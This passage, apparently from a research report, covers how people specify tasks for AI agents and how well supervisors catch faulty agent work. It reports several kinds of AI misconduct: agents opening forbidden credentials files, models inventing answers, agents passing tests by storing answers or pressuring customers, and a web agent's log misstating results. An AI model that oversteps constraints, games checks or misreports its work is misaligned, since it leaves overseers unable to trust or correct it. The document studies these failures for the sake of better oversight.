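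Some evidence suggests that people do know what they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. People who prioritized a quality such as creativity tended to prefer models that other participants had found strong on it, but they did not prefer responses that scored higher on text measures meant to capture that quality. Their priorities therefore seem real but hard to translate into features a program can count.

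Specific complaints were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length in their ratings, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation. Their complaint therefore predicted how they judged new outputs, as a real preference should. The data can't show whether they preferred short answers before they read any long ones.

None of these studies gave different outputs to different groups and compared the criteria they wrote, so they don't rule out the objection. Their results suggest that people's broad priorities are fairly stable, while their detailed standards depend more on what they have seen. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they look at any output. This list may be incomplete, but it lets a supervisor see which standards changed later and ask whether an error or just an attractive layout prompted the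 change.

### How people fill the gaps in a contract

Employers have always delegated work with incomplete instructions. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't state what each side must do in every circumstance, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every event, and writing rules for unlikely ones takes more effort than it is worth. Some requirements are also pointless to write down because no court could verify whether they were met. An employment contract can require good judgement, but a judge would struggle to decide whether an employee had shown it.

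Paying for results doesn't solve the problem. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest, as they do at the support desk that rewards closed tickets. A fixed salary can therefore work better.

Contracts between people work even though they leave much out, partly because the law and trade customs supply some of the missing terms. In the United States, for instance, a sale of goods can be binding even if the parties never settled a price, and the law then sets a reasonable one. Employees also know roughly what their firm is trying to do, and those who exploit a gap in their instructions risk their reputation and their job.

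*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares an AI system's reward to an employment contract, because both are incomplete. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker knows that an employer would object to breaking it. The robot takes the shortest route and knocks it over, because it has no norms or law to fill in what its reward leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that researchers need to build systems that can work out these implied terms as people do.

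Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including laws, professional guidelines and complaints about bad workers, so they can now easily explain why the robot should avoid the vase. It is less clear whether they know the standards of a particular profession or workplace, or whether they act on the norms they can describe.

Szymanski and colleagues gave five language models the same exercise as their human participants. The dietitians drew on professional knowledge, and one asked for cereals with less than 20 percent of the recommended daily limit for added sugar. The models mostly restated the request in general terms. After reading the responses, the models described what the responses contained and did not add criteria for what was missing. However, the researchers ran this exercise in August 2024 with very simple prompts, and much more capable models have since replaced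 all five.

A system that lacks local knowledge can ask for it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested whether language models could discover a person's hidden goal in planning problems by asking questions. One useful question was whether the person wanted a robot to move all the packages or just some. One model, Qwen, used less than 20 percent of its questions purely to clarify the goal.

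Knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee following it. In the data-entry test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models largely stopped inventing answers for the empty file only when the prompt told them to skip what they couldn't solve. An employer normally wouldn't need to give an employee that instruction.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* in a 2017 paper of that name. With this method, an AI system treats the stated goal as evidence of what the person intended, rather than as final, and interprets it in light of the situation the person had in mind when writing it.

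Let g be a possible intended goal, s the stated goal and E the situation the person had in mind. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible goal:

P(g | s, E) ∝ P(s | g, E) · P(g)

P(g) is the probability that the system gave to the goal beforehand. P(s | g, E) is the probability that someone with that goal would have written this statement. The method assumes that people tend to write statements that serve them well:

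P(s | g, E) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the value, to someone who wants g, of a system that pursues s in situation E. The number β measures how reliably people choose a good statement. If β is zero, they choose at random.

Suppose the managers of the support desk can reward either closed tickets or solved problems, and they reward closed tickets. The agent initially treats both as equally likely to be the intended goal. Let V be the number of tickets closed or problems solved, depending on which the managers want, and let β be 0.1.

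If the managers had 100 password resets in mind, either reward would have led the agent to close all 100 tickets and solve all 100 problems. Managers who wanted solved problems were therefore just as likely as managers who wanted closed tickets to reward closed tickets. The agent learns nothing from their choice and still assigns each goal a 50 percent probability.

The desk now receives harder complaints. As before, plan A closes 90 tickets and solves 80 problems, while plan B closes 100 and solves 50. Each plan's expected value is halfway between its two numbers, which is 85 for plan A and 75 for plan B. The agent chooses plan A, although the stated reward favours plan B.

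The result changes if the managers had the harder complaints in mind when they set the reward. Managers who wanted solved problems would then have got 50 by rewarding closed tickets and 80 by rewarding solved problems, so the chance that they would reward closed tickets is only about 5 percent. For managers who wanted closed tickets, the chance is about 73 percent. The agent therefore becomes 94 percent confident that the managers want closed tickets. Plan B now has an expected value of 97 and plan A 89, so the agent chooses plan B.

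Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot whose designer had set rewards for crossing grass and dirt but had never considered lava. A robot that took its reward literally had no reason to avoid lava when it appeared on the map. A robot using inverse reward design treated the reward as uninformative about lava and went around it far more often. It planned cautiously, giving extra weight to the goals under which a route would turn out badly. A cautious support agent might likewise choose plan A even at 94 percent confidence, because plan A solves at least 80 problems if the managers turn out to want that, and the loss is ten closed tickets if they don't.

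The method assumes that the person had a goal before writing anything, and that their statement of it works reasonably well in the situation they had in mind. It also assumes that the system knows what that situation was and includes the true goal among the possibilities it considers. Managers who thought about hard complaints but never realised that an agent might close them unsolved would break the second assumption, and the agent would mistake their omission for a preference.

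Criteria drift challenges the assumption that people have a goal before they see the work. A system can keep updating its estimate of what people want if its outputs only reveal those wants, but if the outputs shape them, there is no fixed goal to estimate. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which models how an assistant can help users discover what they want, makes a similar assumption. It treats users as having wants that they can't express until the assistant suggests something relevant, and that stay in place once discovered. The participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns don't fit this model. *DiscoverLLM* acknowledges that some users may begin with no direction and form their goals entirely through the interaction. The assistant then has more influence over what they come to want, and so over the standard they will use to judge its work.

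## How do people write down what they want, and does it help?

A supervisor who knows roughly what they want still has to choose how to write it down. They can express the same goal as a chat message, a file of rules or a set of tests, but each format specifies some details and leaves the agent to decide others.

### Six forms of specification

Most people start with a prompt. Developers often add a text file of standing instructions, commonly named AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of every session. For larger jobs, the user and the agent may first agree on a plan. In software, this can be a product requirements document, which lists what the product should do, not how to build it.

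Other specifications state how to judge the result. An acceptance test runs the finished program on a particular input and checks the output. A formal assertion is a logical statement that must hold for every input. A grading rubric lists criteria that a person or a language model uses to score the work, and it suits work that no program can check, such as essays.

| Form | What it settles | What it leaves open |
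|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task at hand, in the user's words | Anything the user forgot or thought too obvious to say |
| Standing instruction file | Conventions and prohibitions for every task | The aim of any particular task |
| Agreed plan | The parts of the work, before any of it exists | Whether the finished work follows the plan |
| Acceptance test | The right result in one case | Every case without a test |
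| Formal assertion | One property of the result in all cases | Every property that nobody asserted |
| Grading rubric | Which qualities earn points | Qualities not on the list, and how graders interpret the wording |

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts numbers. A test might require it to turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass. An assertion that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it applies to every input, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The assertion also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

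AI companies also write specifications for the model itself. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave in all conversations, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. These documents influence what a model does when a prompt doesn't cover a situation. Users can't edit them, and publishing them doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

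### Which omissions do the most harm?

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when part of a specification is missing or ambiguous. The researchers wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made six weaker versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools), making 20,160 runs in all. The researchers scored whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints. They judged both against the complete instructions, including rules the agent had never seen.

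When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context made agents use about 66,600 more tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per run without succeeding more often. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points.

Much of that last drop is unsurprising, because an agent can't knowingly follow a rule it hasn't been given, and the researchers had supplied tools that broke the rules. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, but it does suggest that a supervisor is more likely to miss an omitted constraint than an unclear goal. An unclear goal often leads to unfinished work, which is easy to see, whereas an agent that lacks a constraint may finish the work in a forbidden way. In one task, an agent could set every directory permission correctly and still fail on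 compliance because it had opened a prohibited credentials file, which someone who checked only the permissions would not have noticed.

Leaving out a goal, a piece of context or a constraint reduced success more than stating it ambiguously did, so even a roughly worded rule is probably better than none.

Standing instruction files, where people can write down constraints for a coding agent, haven't been shown to improve the correctness of code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested them with four common coding agents. Files written by developers raised the success rate slightly and files written by language models lowered it slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. Both kinds made the work more expensive. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no improvement in correctness in three Python repositories, although it could only rule out gains larger than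 about 10 to 15 percentage points.

The files can still be useful despite these results, because both studies measured whether the code worked, and a rule like "never touch the customer database" has a different purpose. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* found that agents generally followed the instructions in the files. It recommends including only specific instructions that the agent couldn't get from the code, and most constraints fit that description.

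### From a vague request to a usable specification

If the manager of a support desk tells an AI agent to "clear the old tickets," the agent could obey by deleting them.

The manager should first state the purpose. Perhaps 300 customers have been waiting more than two weeks, and some have started to cancel. The manager wants these customers to have their problems solved, or at least to know when that will happen. Stating this rules out deletion and helps the agent handle cases the instructions don't mention.

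The manager can then list exclusions, which are actions that would be unacceptable even if every customer ended up happy, such as issuing large refunds or replying to someone who is threatening to sue. These limits need particular care because the closed tickets may not show that the agent has crossed one.

Examples help most when they cover borderline cases. Everyone would agree that a customer who writes back to say she can log in again has had her problem solved. A customer who received a help article and never replied is a less obvious case, and the manager decides that this ticket should stay open.

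The manager also needs a discriminating test, which is a case where a shortcut would fail. One customer asks for a password reset and mentions in his last line that he was charged twice. An agent that matches tickets to stock replies will reset the password and close the ticket, while an agent trying to solve the customer's problems will also look into the charge. The manager should leave this ticket out of the instructions and check afterwards how the agent handled it, because an agent that knows about the test could handle that ticket well and rush the others.

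Finally, the manager decides when the agent should stop and ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that do research for users, distinguishes agents that ask about a vague request, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the vagueness. Asking makes sense when a wrong guess would be hard to undo. For small matters, stating an assumption saves time and lets the manager correct it later.

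The finished specification might read:

> About 300 customers have waited more than two weeks for help, and some are cancelling. Solve their problems, or tell them when we will. Close a ticket only when the customer confirms that everything they raised is solved. If you sent a help article and heard nothing back, leave the ticket open. Don't delete tickets, refund more than £50 or write to anyone who has mentioned legal action. Ask me before you make any irreversible change to an account, or if more than ten tickets seem to have the same cause. Otherwise, make a reasonable assumption and note it on the ticket.

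This specification still has gaps, such as what the agent should do if a customer confirms that a problem is solved when it isn't. The manager will probably also revise some of the standards after seeing the agent's replies, since criteria drift affects people who write careful instructions too. Trying the specification on 20 tickets before running the agent on all 300 would be sensible.

### When do clarifying questions help?

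An agent can ask for missing details, so the user doesn't have to think of everything. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured how much this helps with software faults. They removed information from 250 fault reports and let a model ask questions before a coding agent began work. Another model, GPT-5, played the user and answered from the full report.

| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Faults fixed |
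|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained for this purpose | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None needed, because the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's questions closed three quarters of the gap in success rate between incomplete and full reports. CLARITI did slightly better than GPT-5 while asking about 40 percent fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions that users could answer and that were likely to affect whether the agent succeeded. For instance, a user can paste in an error message but probably can't explain the order in which a program runs its components. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than with no questions. They think unanswerable questions fill the agent's context with useless material.

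Even CLARITI asked many poor questions. Only about 37 percent of them asked for something that the full report included and the incomplete one left out. A real user might know more or less than the full report contains.

An agent also has to recognise when it doesn't need to ask. One that always asked would catch every vague instruction, but it would also bother everyone who had already been clear. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it was right about whether to ask 83.95 percent of the time. Other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in how often they were right overall. For programming, *CONTRA* (2026) offers the useful rule of asking only when the answer would change what the program does.

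Larger projects are harder. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions but then had to build the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, with the same information, answered questions about what the client wanted. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5 percent on those questions, but only 67 of its 100 programs passed all their tests. A program fails if it gets a single tested requirement wrong, so understanding most of what the client wants may not be enough.

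The records of the original jobs suggest that early questions can uncover most missing requirements. In conversations where the client revealed requirements after the first request, an average of 69.2 percent of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The client may not yet have thought of some of the others by then.

Agents' questions seem to help least when the instructions leave out a constraint. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if someone had answered the agents' questions in their experiment. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under complete instructions. This recovered some of the unfinished work but left most of the constraint violations. One likely reason is that an agent that can finish a job without knowing about a rule has little reason to suspect the rule exists.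 Supervisors should therefore state their prohibitions without waiting for the agent to ask.

### Can non-experts specify expert work?

Someone who has never built a website may not know which decisions they need to make. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help such a person direct a model that knows far more about the subject.

One system starts with a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and divides the project into a tree of smaller decisions. At each branch, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, though the user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The system summarises each answer, uses it to revise the remaining questions, and then writes a product requirements document. For a university website, for example, it asked the user to rank aims such as helping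 people find information, attracting applicants and keeping in touch with alumni.

The researchers needed to know what each user wanted, so they started from existing websites. A language model wrote a requirements document describing each site, and this document served as the user's hidden intention. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert who had this intention but began with only a brief request. A third model scored the final document by the share of the intended requirements it satisfied. There were 37 test cases.

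The researchers compared their system with two baselines. In the first, a coding tool wrote the document straight from the request. In the second, the model and the user discussed the project in an ordinary conversation.

| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
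| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The abstract's 54 percent improvement is for Gemini only, and it compares the system with ordinary conversation, which did worse than asking nothing. The improvement over Gemini's coding tool was 19 percent. For Claude, the system beat the coding tool by less than 4 percent. For GPT-5, it beat the two baselines by 39 and 33 percent. Ordinary conversation made the document worse for two of the three models, so talking to the user for longer doesn't necessarily help.

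The better documents also led to better websites. Sites that Claude Opus 4.5 built from them met 65.6 percent of the intended requirements, according to a model grader, compared with 33.8 percent for sites built from documents produced without questions.

There is much less evidence from people. The researchers hired one non-expert, who used the system on ten cases with the requirements supplied. The scores rose as the person answered more questions, but they didn't try either baseline. The simulated users were only a rough substitute for people. When human annotators agreed on an answer, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 67.7 percent of the time.

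One exchange with the hired user shows a weakness of easy questions. For a tool that monitors website speed, the system asked how sensitive the alerts should be, what counted as "slow" and which regions to cover. The user chose "recommended" for the first two, which is reasonable for someone who doesn't know but leaves those decisions to the system. The resulting document also left out two features in the target: a way for other programs to use the tool and a way to run it from the command line.

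Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer influences later questions. They also say the method isn't meant for safety-critical work.

### Approving an example

People may find it easier to judge a specific result than to describe what they want. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system that clarifies users' programming requests by asking them to judge specific results. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the elements that two lists share. If the lists are 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the answer could be one 2 or two. The user may not have considered whether to keep duplicates, but can probably say at once which answer is right.

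TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests, then runs every test on every program. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether a correct program should pass it. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and can then ask about another test. An even split helps because if five of ten programs pass, either answer eliminates five, whereas if nine pass, the answer may eliminate only one.

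Fifteen programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, each completed three tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, only one of which was correct. With no help, participants gave the right answer 40 percent of the time. When they first approved or rejected two tests, they were right 84 percent of the time and reported much less mental effort. When they had to supply the correct output for each test themselves, they were right 64 percent of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over having no help.

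One test shows why supplying an answer may be harder than approving one. The task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. Because a mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program, they recommend letting users skip any test they are unsure about.

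In a larger automated trial, the share of problems that the top-ranked program solved rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. However, a reference solution supplied the answers in place of a real user, so they were never uncertain or wrong.

### Judging a general rule

An assertion applies to every input, so it covers far more than an example does. If people could check assertions reliably, they could read a line or two of logic instead of the program. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can check assertions reliably.

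The researchers recruited 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers, and asked each to judge ten assertions about the results of short functions. Participants saw the function, a description of its purpose and an assertion written by a language model. They had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it correctly. The study used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Some assertions came with an explanation, which could be accurate, too strict, too loose or simply wrong.

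Participants recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by guessing. Their *false approval rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as right, was therefore 51.0 percent. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

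Participants did worst on a faulty assertion about a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. The assertion looked plausible but kept duplicates from the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10 percent of participants noticed the fault, although 92 percent recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

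What would this mean for someone who relies on such reviews? Suppose a model writes 1,000 assertions and 20 percent are wrong. Reviewers accept 591 of the 800 correct ones and 102 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 693 accepted assertions, 102 are wrong, or about 14.7 percent. More generally, if w is the share that was wrong to begin with,

share wrong after review = 0.51w / (0.51w + 0.739(1 − w)).

The review reduces the error rate from 20 to 14.7 percent, but the reviewers also throw out 209 correct assertions. A specification usually needs more than one assertion, and if errors are independent, five accepted assertions have about a 55 percent chance of including at least one that is wrong. These figures assume that people would perform as they did in the experiment, where about half of the assertions were wrong. If wrong assertions were rarer, reviewers might look less carefully and miss more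 of them.

Explanations didn't help overall, even when they were accurate. Participants did worst with incomplete explanations, which left out part of what the assertion required. They were right 54.3 percent of the time with these and 62.7 percent with no explanation, although the researchers treat that comparison as anecdotal. The difference between incomplete and accurate explanations was statistically significant. Incomplete explanations also made people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

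The researchers then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. They could compare most of the easier assertions with the description clause by clause, so a missing requirement stood out. They often looked for an input that would break an assertion only after they suspected it was wrong. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were mistaken. In the main experiment, people who caught a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Experience with programming or with assertions did not predict who did better.

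The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot. The functions were also short and self-contained, and Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse with more complex code.

TiCoder's users did much better, perhaps because they judged one concrete result at a time. When TiCoder wrongly proposed that "Hello_world" counted as two lowercase words joined by an underscore, every participant asked about this rejected it. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the experiments suggest that a supervisor reviewing an assertion should first work out what it implies for two or three awkward inputs.

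### How checks become proxies

When a supervisor adds a test to catch a shortcut, the agent can find a way to pass that test without achieving the goal. If the sorting program has to pass ten tests, an agent can store the ten answers. The ticket specification requires customers to confirm that their problems are solved, which is a better measure than the number of closed tickets. But an agent could get more confirmations by asking leading questions, or by messaging customers until they say yes just to make it stop. Rubrics have the same problem, since a grader can award points only for what is on the list.

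Zhou and colleagues used a proxy of this kind to train a model to ask better questions. In one version, they rewarded the model only for receiving fewer "don't care" replies. Scores improved on the two document sections used in training. In the original setup, scores fell slightly on two of the three other sections, but they rose slightly on all three when GPT-5 wrote the document. A user may have an opinion about every question and still not have been asked about what matters most.

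Tests are also weak evidence if the agent wrote them. An agent that wrongly believes duplicates should stay in the list will write a program that keeps them and a test that expects them. The program passes because both contain the same misunderstanding. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that having the agent write tests only moves the supervisor's work from checking the code to checking the tests. The assertion experiment suggests that many people won't check the tests well. A supervisor gets more independent evidence by writing at least a few tests from the intended goal, without looking at the agent's solution.

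All this detail takes time to write and maintain. A long list of rules is more likely to contain two that conflict. It can also lock in decisions before the supervisor has seen enough to make them well, or rule out a better solution that nobody had considered. Wang and colleagues think tests are worthwhile when they record a requirement once and save people from checking it repeatedly, but they think tests are too much work for many everyday requests.

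How much to write depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone would notice. A rule that takes ten minutes to write is a waste if it prevents only one mistake that takes two minutes to fix. The £50 refund limit takes only a few words, and without it the agent could give away a lot of money while every customer confirmed that their problem was solved.

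## Do supervisors notice work that looks right but is wrong?

A *silent defect* is a fault in an agent's work that passes the checks provided and gives no outward sign, so supervisors find it only if they look for it. In the most direct experiment on the question so far, programmers found and fixed such faults in 28 of 71 cases. Most of those who handed over a faulty program were confident it was right.

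### Six short programs with planted faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews with 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake, while others realised only afterwards that they had done it. One person stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

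People can only describe the lapses they later discovered, so the researchers followed the interviews with a controlled experiment. They recruited 36 people aged 19 to 35 who could program in Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short programs a gym might need, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect, and one with an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail.

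Participants had to pass the supplied tests before handing over a program. The instructions told them that these tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the program met every requirement. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

| Program | Silent defect | Case that exposes it | Found and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges classes that follow one another, as well as those that overlap | One class ends exactly when the next begins | 1 of 12 |
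| Attendance | Drops members from the list for their second class | A member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Keeps the first status reading for a machine, not the latest | Readings arrive out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the request listed first, not the one made earliest | A member's earlier request appears further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels | The same label appears in capitals and in lower case | 6 of 12 |
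| Billing | Ignores refunds | A member has a charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall figure of 39 percent depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Participants' average confidence hardly varied by comparison, staying between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5 for every program.

### Where the checking broke down

Participants handed over 43 of the 71 programs with the silent defect still in them. In four of those cases they had noticed the defect but failed to fix it, so the false approval rate was between 55 and 61 percent, depending on whether they thought their repair had worked.

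The supervisors did some checking beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases. Dissanayake and colleagues used the records of each session to work out how far this checking went.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
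| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In 40 cases, participants checked something that the program's requirements gave them reason to doubt. The check produced evidence of the fault in 35 of these cases. Participants recognised the fault in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more faults without such a check, at least one of them by reading the code.

The billing program shows why activity wasn't enough. To work out what each member owes, it should add approved charges, ignore cancelled ones and subtract refunds. The faulty version ignores refunds too, as if they were cancellations. If a member pays £40 and gets £40 back, the total should be zero, but the faulty version returns £40.

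Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this fault. Testing a cancelled charge was more relevant, since the requirements cover cancellations, but the program handled those correctly. To find the fault, a participant had to run a test that would expose it, such as a charge paired with an equal refund, and then realise that £40 was the wrong answer. In five cases across the experiment, participants saw output like this and didn't realise what it meant.

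Participants usually struggled to think of the right test. When they had evidence that revealed the fault, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. In more than half of the 43 failures, participants had made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example contained no labels that differed only in capital letters, tried some, and found that the program failed.

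One participant asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that this is useful only if the person knows what the tests cover and can interpret the results.

The classification is somewhat uncertain. Two researchers who labelled the same sample of messages and test code agreed 75 percent of the time. A participant who worked through an example in their head would also have left little trace, so the records may understate how much relevant checking took place.

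### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 percent) where the defect remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they left the defect in and 4.30 when they fixed it, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure.

Asking how thoroughly someone had checked was a little more useful. Participants rated their checking 4.14 out of 5 on average for the programs they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. But a rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. Participants who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more thoroughly than those who gave themselves low ones.

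Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a program when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so this doesn't prove that slower reviews are better. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither the eye-tracking data from special glasses nor the heart rate and breathing data from a watch reliably indicated whether someone would find a defect.

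More skilled programmers fixed more silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7 percent, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages could easily change in a larger one. Less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often delegate work to agents don't necessarily become better at checking it.

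Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8 percent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4 percent) in the second. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds (about 92 and 91 percent of the time), but their checks led to better results in the second. In the first round, they recognised the fault in 11 of the 15 cases where they had evidence of it, compared with 19 of 20 in the second.

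Before the second round, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. One participant had expected to pass all three, and failing made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The improvement could therefore reflect practice, feedback or suspicion of the experiment, and no comparison group went without feedback. Supervisors at work rarely get a score a few minutes after approving something.

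### How long does a warning last?

Across the experiment as a whole, seeing an obvious failure did not make participants measurably more careful with the agent's later work. They fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the obvious failure in a round and 40 percent of those that came after it. This comparison is weak, however, because everyone had already seen an obvious failure by the second round.

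The timing may have mattered more. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had worked on one correct program in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust.

Dissanayake and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because only six people contributed to the group with a correct program in between. The difference remained after they adjusted for program difficulty, but one more success in that group would have doubled its rate. The paper's counts also disagree by one, since these two groups add up to 13 of 35 and the overall figure of 40 percent requires 14. Measuring how quickly vigilance fades would require a larger experiment that varies the delay directly.

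### Checking a web agent's answers

People also miss faults when the work isn't code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study.

In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. On another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

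The second study asked participants to judge finished answers, with different summaries of how the agent had reached them. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Reasonable steps are poor evidence that an answer is right, since an agent can make a mistake in carrying out a sensible plan. Participants identified 39 percent of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the steps and 65 percent when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But they judged different tasks with each summary, which may account for some of the difference.

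For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list. It marked each requirement with a tick, a question mark or a cross, and linked each one to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and the agent's ordinary log for the other four. Overall accuracy was 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the log.

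The new interface did slightly better overall only because nobody rejected a correct answer while using it. It didn't help participants catch more mistakes. Based on the averages in the paper, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, a false approval rate of 46 percent. They did find errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, with an average rating of 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. The green ticks in its checklist may have contributed. The researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The sample was small, and the margin of error for the rise in confidence extends almost to zero.

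Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people focus on the parts that were easiest to verify. Many checked the arithmetic but missed an error elsewhere, much as programmers reran an example that the code already handled correctly.

False approval rates were about half in three experiments, including the one in which programmers judged logical assertions. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the researchers chose the tasks and made about half or more of the outputs wrong. Still, the results suggest that the problem isn't limited to reading code.

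### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

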